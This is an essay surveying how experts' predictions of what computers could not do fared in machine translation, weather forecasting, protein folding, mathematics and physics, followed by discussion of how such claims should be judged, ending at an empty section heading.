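Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist, was one of the first people to work full time on machine translation, at MIT in the early 1950s. According to Time's *Translation Trouble*, he soon gave up hope that a machine could translate literature and aimed for technical prose. By 1960 he had lowered his expectations again. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) called fully automatic, high-quality translation "just a dream which will not come true in the foreseeable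 future".

Bar-Hillel made his case with the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story in which Little John searches for his toy box and finally finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure without thinking because they know that a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

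In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of a word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that even a whole book of context helps only a reader who already knows about boxes and pens. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he said it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know an infinite number of facts, because someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such conclusions when needed.

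Bar-Hillel also warned against thinking that the programs of the day had almost solved translation. By his estimate, a twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English versions. A program that settled sixteen of the words and left three choices for each of the other four would reduce these to 3⁴, or 81. Even with most of the versions eliminated, he thought the remaining work would take many times the effort already spent, and that a few per cent of the work could not be done with any amount of effort.

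Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, saying that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts. Anthony Oettinger, another pioneer of the field, broadly agreed with the critique (Oettinger, 1963). In 1966 a committee advising the US government was similarly pessimistic, and most American funding ended. *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1971) drew on 20 expert consultants to decide whether the goal was a legitimate one for research.

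Progress came from a direction Bar-Hillel had disliked. His argument about the pen was an appendix to a longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, which has a section criticising the overestimation of statistics. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM built a system that relied on statistics almost entirely. They gave it the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

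P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor is the probability that somebody would write *e* in English. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French translation of *e*. The program estimated both from the parliamentary text, and nobody had to write grammar rules.

This method would still have struggled with the word "pen". A program translating the sentence into French has to choose between *stylo*, the writing tool, and *parc*, the enclosure. It would select *parc* only if its texts included enough sentences that put boxes or similar things in playpens, and parliamentary debates rarely mention playpens.

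Google launched a statistical translation service in 2006 and began moving it to neural networks in 2016. A year later, Google researchers designed the Transformer for translation. The language models built on it learn much about the sizes and uses of things from their training text. In 2019 one of them solved 90% of a standard set of 273 puzzles much like Bar-Hillel's, such as working out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Current models also interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen correctly, but that sentence is now a poor test because their training data includes sixty years of discussion about it.

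Bar-Hillel was right about the foreseeable future, since nobody in 1960 could reasonably have foreseen how machine translation would develop. He was also right that good translation requires knowledge of the world. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to collect the facts and give them to the machine, which is indeed a hopeless task.

His practical advice has held up better than his prediction of "never". He wanted researchers to stop waiting for perfect translation and build systems that worked with a human editor, because a translation that is only occasionally wrong still needs checking. Many agencies now work this way, particularly for contracts and medical documents. Machines do worse in the thousands of languages with little written text. The organisers of the main annual machine translation contest titled their 2024 findings "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

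### Weather forecasts without physics

In February 2021 Martin Schultz, an atmospheric scientist at the Jülich research centre in Germany, and his colleagues published *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?* They asked whether deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could completely replace both the physics-based models and the systems that prepare observations for them. They did not rule it out, but thought "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first.

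This was a careful claim with good reasons behind it. Networks had done well with photographs, but in weather data, conditions at one place and time depend strongly on those nearby, and the events that matter most are rare. A network also has no built-in requirement to conserve air and energy.

Nine months later, *Skillful Twelve Hour Precipitation Forecasts using Large Context Neural Networks* (2021) described a network that forecast rain over the United States up to twelve hours ahead, with more skill than two leading physics-based models. Huawei researchers released a paper on global forecasts with Pangu-Weather in November 2022, and Google DeepMind researchers released one on global forecasts with GraphCast that December, less than two years after Schultz and his colleagues called for breakthroughs.

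Both models learned from 39 years of ERA5, an hour-by-hour reconstruction of the world's weather. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction as the current state and repeats the step, forty times for a ten-day forecast. Training adjusted the network to reduce the squared error between its predictions and ERA5. The finished model made a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on a single chip, and it beat the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90% of 1,380 comparisons.

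Schultz and his colleagues were wrong about the breakthroughs, since the new models mostly use adapted versions of networks that already existed in 2021. But "completely replace" was a demanding standard, and GraphCast does not meet it. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, which combines old observations with a physics-based model, and it needs a similar combination for its starting conditions each day. Aardvark Weather, described in Nature in 2025, forecasts directly from observations, but it was also trained on ERA5.

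The European Centre began running its own AI system operationally on 25 February 2025, alongside the physics-based one. It reported that the AI system was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. The AI system's grid is coarser, with points about 28 kilometres apart instead of nine.

The early AI models have a weakness that follows from how they learn. Suppose a storm is equally likely to bring winds of 40 metres a second or to miss and leave winds of 10. A forecast of *x* then has an expected squared error of

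½(40 − x)² + ½(10 − x)²

which is smallest when *x* is 25. A network trained to minimise squared error will therefore learn to forecast 25, a wind speed that will not occur. Averaging like this earns good scores over a year and can hide the one storm that people needed to know about. Newer systems reduce the problem by producing many possible forecasts instead of one average.

A second difficulty with rare events is that a network apparently has to have been trained on comparable events to forecast them. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European Centre's physics-based model still beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the AI models tended to underestimate the records. In another study that year, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and the network then predicted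 weaker storms in place of the strongest ones. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean, the network did better, apparently because it could apply what it had learned from the other oceans. Schultz and his colleagues had been right to worry about rare events, although AI still won on average.

### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it can do. In 1969 the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain could take an enormous number of shapes. In a common simplified version of his calculation, each amino acid has three possible positions, so a chain of 100 has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, shapes. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take about 10²⁷ years. Real proteins often fold within seconds, a contrast that became known as Levinthal's paradox.

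Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search for their shape at random, and that parts of the chain fold first and guide the rest. He did not conclude that computers would never predict a protein's shape. But his number became a standard explanation for why prediction was so hard, and biologists had reason to be pessimistic. In 2010, Myers was still using protein folding as an example of something nobody could compute. Janet Thornton, a structural biologist who had helped judge the field's contest, said after AlphaFold's success that she had begun to think the problem would not be solved in her lifetime.

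That contest, CASP, has run every two years since 1994 and is unusually hard to cheat, because the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. For a decade, the best scores on the hardest proteins stayed around 40 out of 100. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, from DeepMind, raised this to nearly 60. In 2020, 51 years after Levinthal's calculation, AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins, and its median score over all of them was 92.4. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

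AlphaFold 2 starts by comparing a protein with its relatives in other species, rather than searching through Levinthal's shapes. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so positions that change together across species are probably close together in the folded protein. A neural network trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already solved then uses these patterns to predict the protein's shape.

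*It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), a blog post by a former physicist, credits AlphaFold's success to the "mountain of carefully labeled protein structure data". At a commonly quoted $100,000 per structure, laboratories had spent about $17 billion producing that data. Those who say that experiments hold biology back can cite AlphaFold as partial support, because half a century of experiments had to come first.

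AlphaFold 2 did not answer Levinthal's question of how a protein chain reaches its final shape. It normally predicts one static structure, but many proteins work by switching between shapes, and some have no fixed shape. It is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, and it often misses the effect of a single mutation. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules, though less accurately.

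### Mathematics, 2024 to 2026

In 2015 a panel of eminent mathematicians, including Terence Tao, discussed when computers could do mathematical research. Only Maxim Kontsevich thought a machine with human-level ability was plausible within their lifetimes, according to *Tao, Kontsevich and others on HLAI in math*.

By November 2024 the forecasts gave shorter timelines but were still cautious. Epoch AI had recruited more than 60 mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred new problems that take experts hours or days. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that none of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging" and thought that, without a real expert, the only way to solve them in the near term was to combine something like a graduate student with AI and other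 software. According to Wolf (2025), he also predicted that the problems would "resist AIs for several years".

Epoch AI interviewed Tao and three other mathematicians around the same time. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, a Fields Medalist like Tao, guessed it would take about ten years. He put little weight on claims that AI could never do mathematics because it lacked real understanding, since strong chess players had told him much the same about computers and chess.

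The mathematicians' main worry was a shortage of training data. In some research areas, Tao said, only about a dozen papers are relevant. Mathematicians also publish successful proofs and throw away failed attempts, so an AI system has no record of how people recover from a bad idea. Epoch's article mentioned three possible solutions: recording how mathematicians correct their mistakes while working with AI, using proof-checking software to generate training examples, and using reinforcement learning to reward a model for reasoning that reached the right answer.

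AI systems improved quickly on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI wrote that high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but that by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems designed for top human experts. Epoch had added a harder level, Tier 4, and said some of its 50 problems might stay unsolved by AI for decades. In July 2025 the best model solved 6.3% of the Tier 4 problems. Ten months later, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that a new system had solved 23 of the 48 that were not public. Unlike the models Epoch usually tests, that system had no limit on how much computing it used, so the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement.

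The problems also contained more mistakes than their writers had realised. An early check found errors in about one problem in twenty. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed another seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet a colleague that AI would not write papers as good as the best human ones by 2030. He gave AI only a 25% chance of doing so. A year later he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet," as New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* reported.

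In July 2025, just after AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Willison (2025) quoted Litt asking whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answering, "Obviously not." Litt said that Olympiad problems take an hour and a half each while good research takes months or years, and that AI still had trouble with long-term planning and consistency. The proof arrived sixteen months later. However, Litt had denied only that it was *clearly* coming, and had added that some of the obstacles might soon disappear.

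For a while AI's contributions were modest. In 2025 Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano and others tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. It slightly improved on the best known answer in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have got any one of these results in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two, often in areas where they were not experts.

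The results of autumn 2026 were much bigger. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

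Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it the next day. Some critics complained that Anthropic had rushed its release and that it was hard to read, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). A 76,000-line version appeared five days after the first.

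On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which transform the vectors of a space in a regular way, as a matrix does. An operator *T* has an invariant subspace *M* if it never moves a vector out of *M*:

T(M) ⊆ M

In a finite-dimensional complex space of two or more dimensions, every operator *T* has an invariant subspace, meaning a subspace it maps into itself, besides the trivial cases of the zero vector and the whole space. This is because *T* only changes the scale of some nonzero vector *v*, so that *Tv* = *λv*, and therefore maps the line through *v* into itself. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether something similar always holds in a Hilbert space, a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space. Claude built an operator for which it does not. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*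 reported in December 2026 that an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computers checked a formal version.

Tao's three to four years had not yet passed. It is debatable whether these results count as unassisted, since Alpöge had a part in the Riemann proof. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, notes that people supplied both the problems and the history of work on them for the earlier results. This is fair, but mathematicians also usually start from other people's problems and earlier papers.

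Mathematicians have had to revise their view of which work is theirs. In September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), published on OpenAI's own site, reports that by March 2026 he thought AI was "ready for primetime" in both fields. Hvylya's *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think* reports an interview that year in which he still expected teams of humans and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer", because AI offered breadth and people offered depth. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that division between breadth and depth hard to maintain.

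Tao made a different argument in an August talk, described in the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). He said that if AI can soon do a reasonable share of mathematical tasks, mathematicians have to think about their goals and values, including what counts as successful mathematics. Benchmark results can't disprove this argument, and it doesn't address how many mathematicians will be paid to think about these questions.

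### What physicists say is still theirs

The 4gravitons blogger knew this history and described how scholars stay sceptical until AI reaches their own field, but he still claimed in August 2026 that his old field, scattering amplitudes, was special. Physicists there calculate what happens when particles collide, and each extra level of precision, called a loop, makes the work at least exponentially harder. He said he would start to worry if AI, using computers an academic can afford, solved one of the field's big problems, such as a nine-loop calculation in a simplified theory of particles.

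Researchers at Anthropic read the post and did the nine-loop calculation. *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), which appeared seven weeks after the challenge, puts the cost at about $1,000. 4gravitons had thought the calculation would need either an enormous amount of computing or a new idea, and it needed neither. Claude followed a known method, and another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. 4gravitons discloses that Anthropic paid him to write about the result on its site. He considers the problem much easier than a Millennium problem, and sees the result mainly as a sign of what any theorist with $1,000 to spare can now do.

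*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. In September the best models solved about 60%. By the time the set was complete, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was solving nearly 90%. Raju's team gave it the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra's replies placed the mistakes in the human solutions, and these replies were right often enough to bring its score to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3. Raju is not planning a second version because he thinks AI has reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do.

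Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always finds something to comment on.

The physicists Kagan-Kans interviewed therefore no longer say that only they can do the calculations. They point instead to questions that calculation cannot settle. In a Chinese account of the interviews, Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), Daniel Harlow of MIT says that no machine can certify a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile Einstein's account of gravity with quantum mechanics. Karch says the field is short of experiments rather than ideas. To observe quantum effects of gravity directly, physicists would need a machine about a million billion times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider, which with present technology would have a radius of hundreds of light-years.

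Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told The New York Times that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature (Chang, 2026; republished in Russian as *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*). This is a strong argument about what AI can establish by thought alone, but it applies equally to human theorists.

Physicists can still reject a bad theory without an experiment. On 25 November, a Stanford physicist posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had worked on with Astra for months, and OpenAI's leaders shared it widely. The next day, Oppenheim examined the theory in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) and found that it avoided or assumed away the problems that had stalled the same approach in the 1980s. He thinks AI will probably reach quantum gravity eventually but hasn't yet.

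Physicists disagree about how long the rest of their work will remain theirs. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard professor, expects AI to take over far more of it. At a 2026 meeting covered by Physics World, Matthew Ginsberg replied to him that asking good questions was "100% our domain", at least so far. Ginsberg works at Google DeepMind but was speaking for himself, and each man's view runs against his professional interest.

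Schwartz quickly raised his estimate of AI. *Vibe physics*, from March 2026, describes how he used Claude to write a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. Claude's work was sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to check it, and he said AI was not yet doing science from start to finish. By autumn, he expected AI to write complete papers on its own by the following summer. Raju expects that for at least a few more months people will do the thinking and AI the calculating, and says he does not know what will happen after that.

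Even if judgement remains with people, they may find it harder to acquire. Karch says physicists come to understand concepts by grinding through calculations, and he does not see how students can skip that stage. Raju has stopped taking on doctoral students until he has a better idea of what they would face.

### What the four fields had in common

In each of the four fields, specialists had identified a real difficulty, but researchers succeeded with a method that did not have to overcome it in the expected way.

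| Field | What specialists thought was missing | What worked instead | How people check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A hand-built encyclopedia of the world | Knowledge absorbed from vast amounts of text | Comparison with human translations |
| Weather | Fundamental breakthroughs in deep learning | Existing kinds of network and 39 years of records | Waiting a few days |
| Protein shapes | A way through 10⁴⁷ possible shapes | Clues from related proteins and 170,000 known shapes | Laboratory measurement |
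| Mathematics | Enough papers, and records of failed attempts | Practice on problems with checkable answers | Proof-checking software |

The fields had different advantages. Weather forecasters and protein scientists had plentiful data, which their colleagues had spent decades collecting. Mathematicians had relatively little, but a computer can easily check a formal proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. According to Huxiu's account of the interviews, Scott Aaronson gives this as the reason AI succeeded first in mathematics and programming.

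Patel made a similar point to Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the astronomer Johannes Kepler as an example. Kepler spent years trying out relationships between the planets' orbits, including some based on musical notes, and could tell which was right because Tycho Brahe had left him accurate observations. Patel thinks language models could do that sort of guessing if they have data like Brahe's to check against.

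Translation fits less neatly because a sentence can have many good translations. Since 2002, researchers have often scored translation systems by counting the short runs of words their output shares with a human translation, a crude but quick method. Language models also train on an easier target, predicting the next word of a text, for which the right answer is always available. A field may therefore not need a perfect test of its real goal if it has a substitute that is easy to measure and improves along with that goal. The cost of sequencing a genome was also easy to measure, but it did not improve along with patients' health.

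Working around a problem also leaves it unsolved for people who wanted to solve it for its own sake. AlphaFold does not explain how proteins fold, and linguists cannot get a theory of meaning from a translation model. Mathematicians face a similar problem with computer-verified proofs that people struggle to follow. The physicist Juan Maldacena told Kagan-Kans that it does not matter who creates knowledge as long as people can still understand it.

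## What counts as a field giving way

In 1968 David Levy, a chess International Master, bet that no computer would beat him within ten years. He won, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said, "No way." Ten months later the program Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, according to Scientific American (1990). Accounts of experts who underestimated computers are likely to quote Kasparov and leave out Levy, because Levy's prediction was correct.

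Translation, weather forecasting, protein structure and mathematics are well-known cases because specialists in them were badly wrong about computing, so they do not show how often specialists are wrong.

### Why famous examples mislead

Suppose that 20 of every 100 exceptionalism claims fail. If writers quote each sound claim once and each failed claim ten times, 200 of the 280 quotations, or 71%, will be of failed claims.

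In a 2009 talk, Kurzweil listed things that computers could now do but that critics had once said they could not. The reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought this an important point, but complained that Kurzweil was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and ignoring his smartest critics.

Dan Luu, who scored Kurzweil's forecasts at 7%, tried to avoid this problem by starting from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them had poor records. To find forecasters worth comparing them with, Luu had to add some from memory, and admits that this may have biased the results. One of these, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's bad predictions and making very conservative ones of his own. A specialist could get the same score by denying only what no sensible person expects.

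Claims that are still open cause a less obvious error. Suppose 100 specialists each say computers will not do some task within 50 years, and 30 of them turn out to be wrong, at dates spread evenly over the period. After 25 years, 15 of the claims have failed and none has held, because none can hold until the 50 years are up. Someone who counts only the settled claims will conclude that specialists are always wrong, when only 30% of them are. The same error favors optimists, because a forecast that computers will do something within 50 years can come true early but cannot fail until the end.

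Claims without a date are even harder to test. A reader commenting on Armstrong's *AI prediction case study 2* pointed out that "never" is testable but "ever" isn't. One working machine refutes the claim that computers will never do a task, but no number of failed machines refutes the claim that they will do it one day. A sceptic's claim that they won't do it "for a long time" is just as hard to refute.

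### Prediction and explanation

People may disagree about whether a machine has succeeded even when it plainly works. At an MIT symposium in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked the linguist Noam Chomsky about statistical models of language. Chomsky said the models had produced some successes and many failures. He objected to counting "approximating unanalyzed data" as success, a notion he thought was new in the history of science. In his view, a model that predicts what people say does not explain why language is the way it is.

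In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Peter Norvig agreed that engineering success is not the goal of science, but argued that it is evidence a model has got something right. Norvig, then Google's director of research, had spent about 14 years trying to make language programs work with logical rules before he switched to probabilities, and he saw nobody switch the other way. In Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science*, a linguist largely shares Norvig's reaction to Chomsky.

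One of Norvig's examples is the spelling rule "I before E except after C". In a trillion words of English text, "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" can feel like an insight, but it lowers the accuracy to 75%, because words like "science" and "society" are more common than words like "receive".

Another of his examples helps Chomsky more. If each of *n* judges shakes hands with all the others, the number of handshakes is

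h = n(n − 1)/2

A table of the answers for up to nine judges makes the same predictions as the formula for the US Supreme Court, which has nine. If Congress added a tenth judge, the formula would still give an answer, 45, but the table would have no entry. Norvig accepts that the formula is more useful in that case, but regards the two as the same theory. Chomsky wants a theory like the formula, and thinks statisticians are offering something like a very long table.

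The statistician Leo Breiman described a similar split in his own profession in 2001. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a fairly simple process had produced their data and tried to find it. The other 2% accepted any function that predicted new cases well, even if it did not resemble the true process. Breiman favoured the minority because he thought conclusions drawn from a simple but wrong model describe the model rather than nature.

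Chomsky had also made claims about what statistics could do, and these have fared much worse. In 1957 he noted that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although no English speaker had heard either. He took this as a reason to doubt that statistics could capture grammar. Fernando Pereira later trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it made the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the test with a cruder model, using only books published before 1955 so that Chomsky's sentence could not be in the data. That model made the grammatical version about 10,000 times more probable.

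Another of Chomsky's objections was correct, but only about models that choose each word using the previous few. In the sentence "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment," the verb has to agree with "she". If there are enough "evers", "she" is no longer among the words the model uses, so it has no basis for choosing between "fiddle" and "fiddles".

Chomsky's demand for an explanation still stands. He said in 1957, long before probabilistic models worked well, that they gave no particular insight into syntax, so his demand was not a reaction to their success. Translation has therefore given way to computers in a sense that the study of grammar has not, although both deal with the same sentences.

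### The AI effect

Sceptics of AI are often less consistent than Chomsky. The AI effect is the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Kurzweil argued in his 2009 talk that this happens because people dismiss an achievement when they understand how it works and it is no longer mysterious.

Benoît Monin and his colleague Santoro found something similar in experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business. About 800 people read either an article on the AI revolution or one on the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to personality, morality and relationships, which people think machines lack. The experiment shows that news about AI can change people's standards within minutes, but not that the new standards are wrong.

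*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two possible reasons why people replace a test after a machine passes it. They may want to keep machines out, or they may have learned that the test measured less than they thought. In 2019, for example, François Chollet published ARC, a set of puzzles that he hoped would become the new standard for testing AI, and an OpenAI model later partly overcame it. The paper also argues, against people who dismiss a machine's success as brute force, that evolution produced the human brain in much the same way.

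After a machine does a task, it can be reasonable to conclude that the task didn't require a mind. Arithmetic is a good example, because people cannot add without using their minds, but nobody thinks a calculator has one. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* applied this reasoning to Deep Blue and concluded that machines can do many things people had thought only minds could do. That is a reasonable conclusion about minds, but someone who predicted that computers would never win at chess because winning took intelligence was still wrong that they would never win, whatever intelligence turns out to be.

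The same confusion affects forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes how a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early model. Critics largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as AGI. The paper also cites a survey in which experts forecast two milestones that sound nearly identical. Their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers was 2047, but they did not expect a 50% chance of fully automated labour until 2116, 69 years later.

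A lot of money can also depend on the definition. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

### Is the Riemann proof a proof?

Mathematicians and philosophers are now having this kind of argument. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede propose that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. They say AI has not produced a proof by that definition.

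An older definition gives the opposite answer. As Nesterov (2026) explains in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a proof about a hundred years ago as a sequence of formal statements

A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ

in which every statement is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A statement Aᵢ follows if some Aⱼ and "Aⱼ implies Aᵢ" both appear before it. Software such as Lean checks something very like this, so the 17 million lines pass. Most published proofs would not, since De Toffoli and Duede themselves say that human proofs are often full of gaps and unstated assumptions.

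Mathematicians valued understanding before AI began proving theorems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by Bill Thurston, who died in 2012, that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding". Critics can therefore fairly say that a proof nobody can follow leaves out much of what mathematicians want. But if they say it is not a proof, they are redefining the word after a machine has met the formal standard. The new definition might also rule out some very long proofs by people, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills more than ten thousand pages.

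Other mathematicians have criticised AI companies without redefining anything. In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medallists signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that language models could solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but disputed the companies' aims. András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician who admits he fears for his job, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that colleagues often confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not to reserve unsolved problems for them.

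A new standard is most credible when somebody stated it before the machine succeeded and when its supporters admit that the old claim failed, as the medallists in effect did. De Toffoli and Duede support a standard that had been stated beforehand, but they do little to acknowledge that the old claim failed.

### Dreyfus in 1965

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assesses five predictions, including his, and calls much of his paper "astoundingly prescient". Dreyfus noticed that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment, and he correctly expected the optimism of 1965 to fade too. He also saw that computers would struggle with ambiguous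 language and with context.

They thought he took the argument too far. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", that researchers could do nothing at the time that would lead directly to intelligent machines, and that in the long run they would have to think about machines that were not digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of ambiguity.

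Dreyfus later said that he had never called such things impossible. Armstrong and colleagues disregard this and judge only what he wrote at the time, because people tend to misremember their old predictions as having been right. They may still be too generous to him about chess. They credit him with being right that decent chess programs were a long way off, but the program Mac Hack beat him in 1967.

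In 1965 few people had any reason to trust Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, over the specialists. The rival view came from the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. The group that wrote it included the designer of an IBM computer and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They had a careful plan, and thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the Dartmouth group should by all reasonable measures have been more reliable than Dreyfus, but that he proved more reliable than they did. They think computer scientists should have allowed for the possibility that he was right, and watched to see whether the cycle continued. They do not recommend trusting outsiders in general, who are usually wrong.

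### Hofstadter, 1979 to 2023

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would be able to beat everyone. He thought that would take general intelligence, and that a program with general intelligence might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match. Hofstadter told a reporter, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised it didn't, and compared Deep Blue to a machine that flies without flapping its wings.

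The computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote around then, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, that events had thoroughly disproved the forecast, but that in a deeper sense the match showed Hofstadter was "profoundly right". Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where Deep Blue was weak, which is the sort of abstraction the book is about. Davis added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame this ability, as Deep Blue did the following year. He therefore counted Kasparov's win as evidence for the idea but would not have counted a loss as evidence against it.

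Hofstadter's revision is easier to defend. He admitted he had been wrong about chess, and said music and literature were different because they required a soul, which left machines a harder test to pass. His interest in how people think was also long-standing, rather than a new excuse. In a 2013 profile, excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), he was still complaining that very few people cared how human intelligence works.

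Hofstadter did not raise the standard again when language models began to write fluently. In Kim's 2023 interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he said he had expected it to take hundreds of years for a machine to come close to the human mind. He was astonished that a network whose signals travel in only one direction could produce so much, and said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He wavered between five and twenty years as the time it would take machines to eclipse people. He hated the idea, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain his change of mind.

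According to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, many people had cited his criticisms of two earlier language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, but the interview in which he described his change of mind seemed to have gone unnoticed at first. Readers can therefore keep quoting his criticisms without knowing that he no longer agrees with them.

### Scoring the claims

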